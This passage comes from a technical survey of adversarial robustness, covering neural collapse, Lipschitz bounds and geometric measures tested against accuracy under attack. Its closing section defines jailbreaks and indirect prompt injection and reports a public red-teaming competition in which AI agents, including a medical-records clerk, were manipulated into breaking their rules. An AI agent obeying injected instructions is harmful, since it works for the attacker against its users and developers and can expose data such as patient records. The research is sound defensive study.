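Huang and colleagues enlarged six parts of the map. The points for clean and attacked images from the same scene were clearly separated in four parts and nearly coincided in the other two. The pattern still reduced mean confidence from 84.30% to 39.38%, and 392 of the 525 attacked images fell below the threshold, a failure rate that the paper gives as 74.8%.

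The near-coincidence may arise because much of the variation in these features seems, from the clusters by scene, to come from the surroundings, which the clothing doesn't change. The final layer, however, responds to the features that indicate a person. Detectors of this kind convert a score into a confidence with an S-shaped function, which gives about 85% for a score of 1.7 and about 40% for −0.4. Lowering this score, a weighted sum of features, by 2.1 is therefore enough to hide a person, and that shift could be small compared with the differences between street photographs.

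A simpler possibility is that the 133 attacked images in which the detector still found the person are concentrated where the points nearly coincide. The confidence figures cover all the images together, so they can't show whether this is true.

The shift elsewhere on the map is also ambiguous. The clean and attacked images are different photographs, not two versions of the same one, and a harmless but equally bold pattern might also shift the features. Huang and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign that their pattern suppresses the features that indicate a person. As evidence, they report that average feature strength in another detector, YOLO-v2, was lower with their pattern (3.21) than with three earlier ones (3.42 to 3.63). But they give no figure for ordinary clothing, so the comparison doesn't show that the pattern weakens features relative to a clean image.

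Although attacked images separated from others on the map, NapGuard, a program designed to spot adversarial patterns, flagged only one of 525 photographs in the same study. In general, visible separation does not make attacked inputs reliably detectable when the attacker knows about the detector.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a related limit. If a detector either rejects or correctly labels every version of an image within a distance ε, one can build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the detector accepts the original image, which is within ε/2 of the input. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, so its label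 is correct.

Such a classifier would be far too slow to use, but its existence is a reason to doubt very strong claims about detection. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

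## Networks with well-separated classes and no robustness

Many published feature maps show only clean images. Like clean accuracy, these maps are a poor guide to robustness because they describe the network only at unaltered images. Even when the clusters are compact and widely spaced, a small change may still push an image from one class into another.

### Neural collapse

The tidiest clusters come from a common way of training. A network often classifies every training image correctly long before training ends, and developers continue because the loss is still falling. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in three families of networks on seven datasets. They found that the penultimate-layer features settle into a simple pattern, which they named neural collapse. It has four parts:

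- The features of all training images in a class contract towards a single point, the class centre.
- The class centres become equally distant from their common average and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's centre.
- The network ends up choosing the class whose centre is nearest.

Three class centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centres, measured from the average of all the centres, is $-1/(C-1)$, so the ten centres of CIFAR-10 are about 96 degrees apart. Papyan and colleagues proved that the last two parts of neural collapse follow from the first two if the last layer separates the classes with the largest possible margin.

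The contraction applies to training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it does not hold for test images in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and describes settings where more collapse on training images is associated with worse test performance. Clean test images still tend to cluster by class in an accurate network, and t-SNE makes the clusters look more distinct than they are.

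### The missing quantity

Suppose an image's features $R(x)$ must move by at least $m$ before the network changes its answer. In a fully collapsed network, $m$ is half the distance between two class centres. Suppose also that near this image the network stretches any change to the input by at most a factor $L$. A change δ that fools the network must then satisfy

$$m \;\le\; \|R(x+\delta) - R(x)\| \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\delta\| \ge \frac{m}{L}$$

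No change smaller than $m/L$ can succeed. $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this relationship to calculate guarantees for large networks. Such guarantees are usually calculated from the class scores instead of the features. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), the guaranteed ℓ2 distance is the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest, divided by $L\sqrt{2}$. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is needed because the gap between two scores can change up to $\sqrt{2}$ times as fast as the full list of scores.

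Clean features determine $m$ but give only a lower bound on $L$. If two images of different classes are a distance $d$ apart and each has a margin of $m$, their features are at least $2m$ apart, so the network must stretch changes by a factor of at least $2m/d$ somewhere between them. It could do this gradually along the whole path or abruptly right beside one of the images.

A large $m$ also doesn't show by itself that a network is robust. Multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10 makes both $m$ and $L$ ten times larger and leaves every prediction unchanged.

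Two networks can compute identical features for every test input, with $m = 1$, but have different values of $L$. If $L$ is 2 in the first network, no change smaller than 0.5 can fool it. If $L$ is 1,000 in the second, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.001. Both networks have the same clean accuracy and the same t-SNE maps.

A one-dimensional example shows that the second network can really fail that close to a test input. The input is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, each network computes one feature, and the sign of the feature is the answer. The test set consists of $x = 0$, which belongs to the negative class, and $x = 1$, which belongs to the positive class. The two networks compute

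$$f(x) = 2x - 1, \qquad g(x) = 2x - 1 - 998\,\max\big(0,\; 0.002 - |x - 0.998|\big)$$

| Input $x$ | First network, $f(x)$ | Second network, $g(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (test input) | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| 0.998 | 0.996 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0 |
| 1 (test input) | 1 | 1 |

The first network has a slope of 2 everywhere, and its answer changes halfway between the test inputs. The second has a narrow dip beside $x = 1$ with a slope of up to 1,000, so lowering that input by slightly more than 0.001 changes the answer.

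In both cases the guarantee at $x = 1$ equals the exact distance to failure, but it is often much smaller. If the minus sign before 998 becomes a plus, the dip turns into a spike. The steepest slope is still 1,000 and the guarantee is still 0.001, but the input now has to move by 0.5 before the answer changes. A network with a large $L$ can therefore be fragile but need not be. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves a guarantee of this kind and shows that it is the best possible if we know only the network's Lipschitz constant.

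Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, constructed a two-dimensional counterexample in which every clean input is fragile. The inputs are points $(u, v)$ in a square. Class 1 consists of (0.25, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.6), and class 2 of (0.75, 0.4) and (0.75, 0.6). One feature depends on $u$ and determines the class, while the other depends on $v$ and gives each class some internal spread.

Two narrow triangular bumps in the first feature begin exactly at $u = 0.25$ and $u = 0.75$. They don't affect the clean inputs, but moving any of the four inputs a small distance η to the right takes it to the peak of a bump and flips the network's prediction. Without the bumps, every input would be 0.25 from the decision boundary.

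The distance η can be made arbitrarily small without changing the clean features, class scores, loss, or scatter within and between classes. So no calculation from these quantities alone can guarantee a minimum distance to failure. But the construction needs steeper bumps as η shrinks, and Alqithami notes that it doesn't identify why trained networks fail.

### A penalty that tightens classes

Alqithami also measured the robustness of networks trained to have tighter classes. *CÆNL* is mainly about active learning, in which a program chooses which images people should label next. During training, Alqithami penalized the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter whenever it exceeded a target, and a feedback rule adjusted the penalty's strength. The networks were 50-layer residual networks trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with labels for 60% of the training images.

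The study includes two sets of runs and tested only the earlier networks against an attack. The penalized and unpenalized networks in the table were both trained on images that the program chose because the network was most uncertain about them.

| Runs per method | Penalty | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Scatter within classes ÷ between classes | Correct under AutoAttack at 8/255, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
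| Six, earlier | No | 71.46 | 4.0 | 0 or 1 |
| Six, earlier | Yes | 73.36 | 1.6 | 0 or 1 |
| Ten, later | No | 71.68 | 4.0 | No attack |
| Ten, later | Yes | 73.42 | 1.6 | No attack |

The penalty more than halved the relative scatter and raised clean accuracy by nearly two points in both sets, but the earlier networks had practically no robustness with or without it. The earlier set also included ten other methods, and no network from its 72 runs gave more than one correct answer under attack.

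These results don't rule out a small gain in robustness. The budget of 8/255 is twice the usual one for ImageNet, and when every network scores almost zero, it's impossible to tell whether one needed slightly larger changes than another. Alqithami tried smaller budgets in a pilot study with a different penalty and found no clear overall advantage over a baseline that picked images at random. The scatter within classes also remained larger than the scatter between them, so the classes were still far from collapsed.

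### An attack on fully collapsed networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested networks whose training features had collapsed. (This is a different team from the one that compared 18 ImageNet models.) They trained an 18-layer residual network and a VGG network on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes through the data, then attacked the training images with ten-step PGD at 8/255.

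Random noise of similar size barely disturbed the collapsed pattern in the undefended networks, but the attack destroyed it. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by true class, the features in a group no longer gathered around one point, and the group centres were no longer evenly spread.

A pattern reappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by predicted class. The centre of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean centre of that class, although its distance from the average varied. They call this cluster leaping. They didn't assume it would happen, because the attack was designed only to raise the loss on the true class and could have left the features far from every class centre.

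The groups in this test had very unequal sizes, so the researchers also ran a targeted attack that pushed each class towards the next one in a fixed cycle. It succeeded on every image. The group centres were again evenly spread in direction and close to the clean ones, but their lengths were unequal and there was more scatter around them. The results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

In a collapsed network the boundary between two classes lies halfway between their centres, so a change of at most 8/255 moved the features roughly twice as far as needed to cross it. Collapse had made $m$ large compared with the spread within a class, but $L$ was more than large enough to cancel this out. Mao and colleagues found attacked trucks in the middle of the bird cluster, which suggests that their features moved similarly far. Su and colleagues measured angles between the original features, so the distortions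 of t-SNE can't explain their result.

Adversarial training also led to collapse when it continued until the network classified every attacked training image correctly. Clean and attacked features each formed the evenly spread pattern, and the two patterns coincided, though the attacked features were somewhat more scattered. Clean training features therefore collapse in both fragile and robust networks, so distinguishing these networks requires looking at the attacked features.

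This alignment holds for training images but not for test images, on which the adversarially trained networks had less than 40% accuracy under attack. Part of the alignment therefore reflects how closely these networks had fitted their training data.

Collapse isn't necessary for robustness either. Su and colleagues also trained robust networks with TRADES until the loss was close to zero. The measures of scatter and uneven spread stayed about ten times higher than after adversarial training, and the class centres never came close to being evenly spread.

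They also built simple classifiers from the class centres at early layers of the undefended networks. These classifiers still labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, which fits the layer-by-layer finding that attacked features are close to the clean ones in the early layers. But the attack targeted the whole network, so this figure doesn't measure the simple classifiers' robust accuracy. An attack aimed at them could lower their accuracy much further.

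### Evidence that separation helps

Papyan and colleagues list better robustness among the benefits of neural collapse. They attacked 100 test images per network with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's prediction, and divided the size of that change by the size of the image. This ratio kept rising after the network had stopped making errors on its training images. The median increase across networks was 0.025 and the mean was 0.245, so a few networks account for most of the mean.

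This shows that robustness and collapse increased during the same period, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. DeepFool can also miss smaller changes that would fool the network, so its distances are upper bounds on the smallest change needed. However large the gain in robustness was, the collapsed undefended networks of Su and colleagues had essentially no accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

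Mustafa and colleagues trained for separation directly, and their argument for doing so has the same gap. They state that if no attack within the budget can move an image's features by more than λ, a margin of more than 2λ between classes guarantees robustness. That is correct, but λ can be as large as $L$ times the budget, and their training loss does not limit $L$. The strong attacks in AutoAttack left a network trained this way with almost no accuracy.

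Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fixed the class centres as far apart as possible before training, then trained the network to minimize the squared distance between each image's features and the centre of its class. They reasoned that robust training needs more examples than ordinary training, and that dense clusters could make better use of the existing examples. They report much better robustness, even under attacks adapted to the defence, with similar clean accuracy.

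Pang and colleagues designed those adapted attacks themselves, so the result isn't independent confirmation. Their method lets the developer set the distance between the centres, which controls $m$, but the loss has no term that limits how far a small change to an image can move its features.

Researchers are still pursuing the idea. *3D-ANC* (2025) spreads class centres evenly to make 3D point cloud recognition more robust. *CCAR* (2026) argues that ordinary neural collapse is the wrong kind because it distributes information across all feature dimensions. It instead enforces a block structure, which is meant to leave nearly empty regions that absorb an attack's effect. Whether these regions are wide enough depends on how far an attack can move the features.

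The gain from triplet-loss training is better evidence for separation, but it came on top of adversarial training.

The case for separation is strongest when the network's design limits $L$. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes networks that can't stretch any input change, so $L$ is at most 1. If training ignores the margin, the guarantees for such a network are correct but close to zero. A loss that rewards larger margins makes them useful. Tsuzuku and colleagues also report that their training method, which accounts for both the margin and the Lipschitz constant, greatly enlarged the guaranteed region around each image. Because these gains are proved, they don't depend on the strength of any attack.

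## Numerical measures of features tested against accuracy under attack

A network's features on clean images don't show how far a small change to an image can move them. Several researchers have therefore measured this movement, or other properties of a network's features and gradients, and checked whether these measures rank networks in the same order as accuracy under attack. Two recent studies report that the rankings differ. In both, most of the difference comes from comparing results obtained with different attacks or attack budgets.

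### Three measures of how features move

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks to recognise MNIST digits. Each network had two hidden layers, the second with 64 features. Trained on only 1,000 images, the networks reached clean accuracies of about 86% to 92%. Three had ordinary training. The other 45 had adversarial training, using three kinds of attack and five budgets, with three random starts for each combination.

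Ismalej and colleagues then compared the penultimate-layer features of 1,000 test images with those of their attacked copies. Let $h_i$ be the features of clean image $i$ and $h'_i$ the features of its attacked copy. Normalised displacement is the average distance that the attack moves an image's features, divided by the median distance between two clean images:

$$d_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|h_i - h'_i\|}{\text{median}_{i,j}\,\|h_i - h_j\|}$$

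A value of 0.4 means the attack moves an image by 40% of the typical distance between two clean images. Without the division, doubling all of a network's features would double its displacement.

Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose clean original is among their ten nearest clean images. If $N_{10}(h'_i)$ is the set of those ten neighbours, then

$$R_{10} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\,i \in N_{10}(h'_i)\,\big]$$

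where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the clean and attacked images as two clouds of points. It uses a similarity $k(u,v) = e^{-\gamma\|u-v\|^2}$, which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. The constant γ is one divided by the squared median distance between points. The squared discrepancy is

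$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(h_i,h_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(h'_i,h'_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(h_i,h'_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each cloud, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between them. MMD is zero when the clouds coincide, so, like CKA, it can miss a swap of whole classes.

### A ranking reversed by unequal attacks

All three attacks take a single step based on the gradient of the loss and differ only in how they scale it. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget ε. The second attack scales the gradient to an ℓ2 length of ε. The third, which Ismalej and colleagues call the ℓ∞ attack, scales the gradient so that its largest entry equals ε, and all the other pixels move less. FGSM and the ℓ∞ attack therefore have the same nominal budget, but FGSM changes the image far more. At the highest level, where both have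 a budget of 32/255, the average ℓ2 length of the change was 2.63 for FGSM, 1.50 for the ℓ2 attack and 0.64 for the ℓ∞ attack.

Ismalej and colleagues first measured each defended network's accuracy under the attack used in its training. At the highest budget, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost only 17.3 points of accuracy, compared with 32.6 for the FGSM-trained networks and 39.8 for the ℓ2-trained ones. But the ℓ∞-trained networks did worst on the geometric measures, which were averaged over all three attacks. Their features moved the farthest (0.233), and their neighbour recovery was the lowest (30%). Ismalej and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy and feature stability can rank the same defences in opposite ways.

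The reversal disappears when all the networks face the same attack. The table gives averages over three networks at the highest budget.

| Training | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Under the ℓ2 attack (%) | Under the ℓ∞ attack (%) | Displacement under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 53.3 | 38.9 | 75.6 | 0.206 |
| ℓ2 attack | 48.5 | 49.9 | 75.8 | about 0.25 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 19.2 | 24.8 | 74.1 | 0.300 |
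| Ordinary | 3.8 | 9.2 | 51.4 | 0.414 |

Accuracy and displacement rank the four kinds of network in the same order under FGSM, and they also agree at the next two budgets down. Under the ℓ∞ attack, both other kinds of defended network score slightly higher than the ℓ∞-trained networks. The ℓ∞-trained networks seemed to have an advantage because that attack is easy to withstand. Even an undefended network keeps 51.4% accuracy under it, almost as much as an FGSM-trained network keeps under FGSM.

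Ismalej and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that at the middle budget an undefended network loses 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack. In an earlier presentation, *Geometry of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Ismalej left the cause of the contradiction to future work. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues treat the unequal attacks as a reason to prefer geometric measures, because these let researchers compare every network under every attack. But accuracy allows the same comparison. Averaged over the three attacks at the highest budget, it is 55.9% for FGSM training, 58.1% for ℓ2 training, 39.4% for ℓ∞ training and 21.5% for ordinary training. Displacement also depends on the attack, so researchers who use it must still choose a test.

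The measures still differ in two ways. First, they give different estimates of how much a defence helps. ℓ∞ training lowers the displacement under FGSM from 0.414 to 0.300, more than half of the reduction from FGSM training. But it lowers the loss of accuracy only from 85.6 to 72.1 points, about a quarter of the improvement from FGSM training. Reducing the displacement keeps an image correctly classified only if its features no longer cross the decision boundary, so features can become considerably more stable before accuracy improves much.

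Second, MMD ranks the networks differently from accuracy under the ℓ2 attack. Squared MMD, computed on the 64 features at the highest budget, is lowest for the ℓ∞-trained networks, at 0.0065, compared with 0.0072 for ℓ2 training and 0.0089 for FGSM training. Yet the ℓ∞-trained networks are the least accurate of the three under this attack, by a wide margin. All the networks face the same attack, so unequal difficulty can't explain the result. MMD doesn't measure which image moved where or where the decision boundaries lie, so it is a doubtful way to rank defences. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only three networks of each kind.

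None of these accuracies establishes real robustness, because every attack in the study takes only one step.

### What a three-dimensional embedding adds

The displacements and recoveries that Ismalej and colleagues emphasise are in a three-dimensional map of the features, not in the 64 features themselves. They made the map with M-PHATE, which links neighbouring points in a graph, simulates random walks on it and places points close together if walks from them tend to reach the same places. They also linked each clean image to its attacked copy, with a stronger link for closer pairs. The pairing therefore partly determines the distances between clean and attacked images that the map is supposed to show.

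They repeated the measurements on the original features, and neighbour recovery turned out very different:

| Network | Attack and budget | Recovery in 64 dimensions (%) | Recovery in the embedding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | FGSM, 4/255 | 100 | 78.3 |
| Ordinary | FGSM, 16/255 | 87.4 | 24.7 |
| ℓ∞-trained | ℓ∞ attack, 16/255 | 100 | 83.7 |

In the second row, seven out of eight attacked images still had their clean version among their ten nearest clean images in the network's features. The figure from the embedding is only 24.7%, which wrongly suggests that the attack moved most images away from their original neighbourhoods. The undefended networks classified only 29.6% of the attacked images correctly, because small shifts in the right direction were enough to change most of the answers. Neighbour recovery in the features barely detects such shifts. The embedding's figure happens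 to be close to the accuracy only because the projection exaggerates how many neighbourhoods changed.

Much of the difference probably comes from the number of dimensions. Shrinking a ball to a quarter of its radius leaves 1/64 of its volume in three dimensions, but only about a millionth in ten. An image that an attack moves by a quarter of the typical distance between images will therefore pass many other points in a three-dimensional picture, but hardly any in a space with many more dimensions. The number of dimensions has less effect on displacement. In the third row of the table, displacement is 0.072 in the original features and 0.089 in the embedding.

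The embedding also changes the results of a significance test. Ismalej and colleagues shuffled the labels "clean" and "attacked" 1,000 times and recorded how often the MMD between the shuffled groups was at least as large as between the real ones. For the ℓ∞-trained networks in the third row, this share was 99.7% in the original features and 21.8% in the embedding. They interpret a share near 100% as a sign that the attack left the features essentially unchanged, but the test can't support that because it is designed for independent samples, and each attacked image here is an altered copy of a clean one. The two groups therefore resemble each other more than two random groups would, even if every image has moved.

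### Loss curves and accuracies at different budgets

A similar mismatch affects Durgule's study of three Fashion-MNIST networks, one trained normally and two trained adversarially. The two adversarially trained networks are about equally accurate under PGD at a budget of 0.1, but at 0.2 the accuracy of the one trained with the smaller budget falls to 8.4%, compared with 68.2% for the other.

Durgule wanted to know whether the course of an attack reveals more than its final result. For 3,000 correctly classified images per network, Durgule recorded every step of a 20-step PGD attack and tracked three quantities:

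- the loss at each step
- the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, which is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction and about 0 if the two directions are unrelated
- the first step at which the network's answer was wrong

The loss rose quickly in the ordinary network and slowly in the two defended networks, where it reached similar final averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Because those two networks differed by 60 points in robust accuracy, Durgule concluded that average loss doesn't reliably distinguish strong defences from weak ones.

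But the loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are expected. The gap of 60 points exists only at 0.2, and there the curves would probably separate. When a network gives the wrong answer, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. At 0.2 the weaker network fails on about 90% of the images it originally classified correctly, which puts its average loss above roughly 0.6, higher than either network's loss at 0.1. Durgule also recorded the attacks at 0.2 but presents only the curves for 0.1.

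The gradients support a more limited version of Durgule's conclusion. At the first step, the average similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The two networks are about equally robust at this budget, so a steady gradient is not a measure of robustness there. Two defended networks are too few to show whether an unsteady gradient at 0.1 goes along with better robustness at 0.2. An unsteady gradient is also harder for PGD to follow, which is a reason to check the 68.2% with AutoAttack, as Durgule suggests for future work.

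Durgule considers the step of first failure the most informative of the three measures. Most images failed after the first step in the ordinary network, while many survived the whole attack in the defended ones. Surviving the whole attack is almost the definition of robustness to it, so this measure largely repeats accuracy under attack. It adds the timing of the failures, but it barely separates the two defended networks at 0.1, where their accuracies imply that about 85% and 89% of the images they originally classified correctly survive.

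### Class distances in self-supervised networks

Unequal tests can't explain every failure of a geometric measure. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared eight undefended networks with the same 50-layer residual design. One learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. The other seven were self-supervised, meaning they learned features from the same photographs without labels, for example by giving two altered views of one photograph similar features. For CIFAR-10, Çağatan and colleagues either trained only a linear classifier on the existing features or fine-tuned the whole network. They then measured distances between images of different classes and between images of the same class.

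These distances did not correlate meaningfully with the differences in robustness, with or without fine-tuning. This fits the earlier argument that the spacing of clean features doesn't limit how far a small change can move them. However, the test is weak because it covered only eight networks, all of them fragile. On ImageNet, none kept more than 1.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at the larger of two budgets.

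Çağatan and colleagues had more success with a ratio that compares clean and attacked images. Let $f$ be an image's penultimate-layer features, $l$ its list of class scores, and $f'$ and $l'$ the same lists after a weak FGSM attack. The direction ratio is

$$D = \frac{\text{mean}\,(1 - \cos(l, l'))}{\text{mean}\,(1 - \cos(f, f'))}$$

The ratio is large when the attack changes the direction of the class scores much more than that of the features, which means the last layer amplifies the change. With linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, the network SwAV had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%.

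The direction ratio reportedly predicts the loss of accuracy strongly when only the linear classifier is trained, with an R² between 0.56 and 0.85 on three datasets. R² is the share of the variation between networks that a fitted formula accounts for. After fine-tuning, R² was 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.05 on CIFAR-100.

These figures overstate how well the direction ratio alone predicts accuracy under attack, because the formulas in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, also include a second ratio, which compares the lengths of the two changes. With eight networks, even two random quantities would produce an average R² of 0.29. A fit to the rounded values in the main paper, using the direction ratio alone, gives an R² of about 0.50 for CIFAR-10, 0.41 for CIFAR-100 and 0.30 for ImageNet. When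 Çağatan and colleagues pooled all the datasets and both kinds of training, the two ratios together gave an R² of 0.24. Computing either ratio also requires running an attack, and anyone who has done that can measure accuracy under attack directly by counting the errors.

### The dimension of the region assigned to a class

Salvatore and colleagues provide better evidence that a geometric quantity tracks robustness. In the space of all possible images, most of which are meaningless to a person, they studied the region where a network gives a class a probability above 90%. They call this region the network's perceptual manifold for that class, and predicted that it would have fewer dimensions in robust networks.

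To sample such a region, they start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of the class, until it passes 90%. They then estimate the number of dimensions in which the samples spread out. Their main estimate is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

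Three equal variances give a value of 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a region of $d$ dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability $2^{-d}$. This happens half the time on a line but only about once in a thousand cases in ten dimensions. The method underestimates the dimension of high-dimensional regions unless the number of samples is enormous.

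Salvatore and colleagues applied both methods to 18 CIFAR-10 networks listed on RobustBench, including an undefended one, and averaged over the ten classes. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, in the undefended network to about 250 in the most robust ones. The second estimate fell from at least 500 to about 150. For natural images of a single class, the two methods give about 10 and 20, far below the values for even the most robust networks. None of the networks had been trained to reduce this dimension. The same trend appeared on ImageNet among networks with at least 70% clean accuracy.

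They describe the negative correlation as clear but give no coefficient, so it is hard to say how much better the dimension ranks defended networks than clean accuracy does. Clean accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.53 with robust accuracy on RobustBench's full CIFAR-10 list.

Their explanation is that a region with more dimensions is closer to every image. They illustrate it with a region shaped like an ellipsoid that extends in only $d$ of the $D$ dimensions of image space. For a random image and a randomly placed ellipsoid, the other dimensions contribute an average of

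$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

to the squared distance between them. With $D = 3{,}072$, this is about 509 for a region of 20 dimensions and 2 for one of 3,060. The real networks behaved similarly. The squared distance from a noise image to the sample that the search reached was about 600 for the networks with the lowest dimensions and close to zero for those with the highest. Starting from natural images of other classes gave slightly smaller distances that correlated strongly with those from noise.

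However, the dimension and the distance are not independent evidence. A million pure noise images, matching the sample size in the CIFAR-10 analysis, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The undefended network's value of 3,060 therefore describes noise that the search hardly had to change before the network became confident, so the participation ratio partly measures how far the search moved each image. The search also closely resembles a targeted attack that starts from noise and has no limit on how much it can change the image, which makes a link with robust accuracy less surprising.

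A test with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, supports this interpretation. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that match either a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. The regions they found had practically the same dimension for both kinds of text, and all the samples looked like noise.

Part of the trend could also reflect differences in the networks' confidence, because the threshold is fixed at 90%. Undefended networks often give the correct class a probability of 95% or more on CIFAR-10 test images, but robust networks typically give it only 60% to 70%, so the search may have to go farther to reach 90% on a robust network. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by the same positive number would change which images pass the threshold without changing any answer or the network's robust accuracy. Repeating the measurements with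 a threshold adjusted to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the trend is due to confidence.

Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks with masked gradients, because sampling their regions would have taken much more computation. An independent check would be most useful for these networks, since testing them with attacks tends to overestimate their robustness.

Comparing classes within a network could test the idea further. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples for deer, dogs and horses looked recognisably like those animals, and their regions had participation ratios of only 80, 133 and 140. In another network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and no sample was recognisable. If low dimension protects a class, a network's low-dimensional classes should also be the hardest to attack. Testing this within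 one network would keep the architecture and training the same, but Salvatore and colleagues compare each class's dimension only with the network's overall robust accuracy. They also didn't train a network to have lower-dimensional regions, which would be the most direct test of their claim that robustness requires them.

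## Language models: benchmark scores, adversarial prompts and hidden states

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image models. To test whether it carries over to language models, researchers need different measures of ordinary performance and of success under attack. They also have no agreed measure of how much an attacker may change the input.

### What replaces clean accuracy and the perturbation budget

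For language models, the nearest equivalent of clean accuracy is the score on ordinary benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) or MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects). Researchers treat high scores as a sign of general capability.

Most research on adversarial prompts studies jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. An injection is indirect if the attacker puts it in material that the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Indirect injections mainly threaten agents, which are models that act through software tools.

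Attack success rate takes the place of robust accuracy. For tasks with a correct label, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, define it as the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

By this measure, the PGD attack that lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 45.8% had a success rate of 47.5%. In studies of agents, the success rate is instead the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts or user sessions, so those rates are not comparable with this one and are not always comparable with each other.

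No small ε limits the attacker. For images, a small budget keeps the correct answer the same, but an attacker can rewrite a prompt completely. Researchers instead limit which text the attacker controls, how many attempts are allowed, or how much computation the attack may use. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

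$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A success rate of 0.5% per attempt then gives a 39% chance of success within 100 attempts.

Benchmark scores and attack success rates also usually come from different tasks. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images, but a GPQA score sets no such limit on resistance to prompt injection, so only experiments can show whether the two are related.

### Two public competitions

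*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a month-long public competition in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 leading language models in 44 simulated settings. One agent was a medical clerk with access to patient records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of violation the organizers targeted.

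Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions, with rates of 5.7% for direct attacks through the chat and 27.1% for indirect ones. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per target behaviour, models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten attacks most models did so for nearly all of them. These attacks had all worked before, so they are much stronger than a typical new attempt.

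More capable models, as measured by GPQA, tended to be somewhat less vulnerable to attacks transferred from other models, with large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability benchmarks, but was not proportionally more robust. Extra reasoning before answering helped Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Zou and colleagues conclude that robustness has only a limited correlation with capability, model size or the computation used for reasoning.

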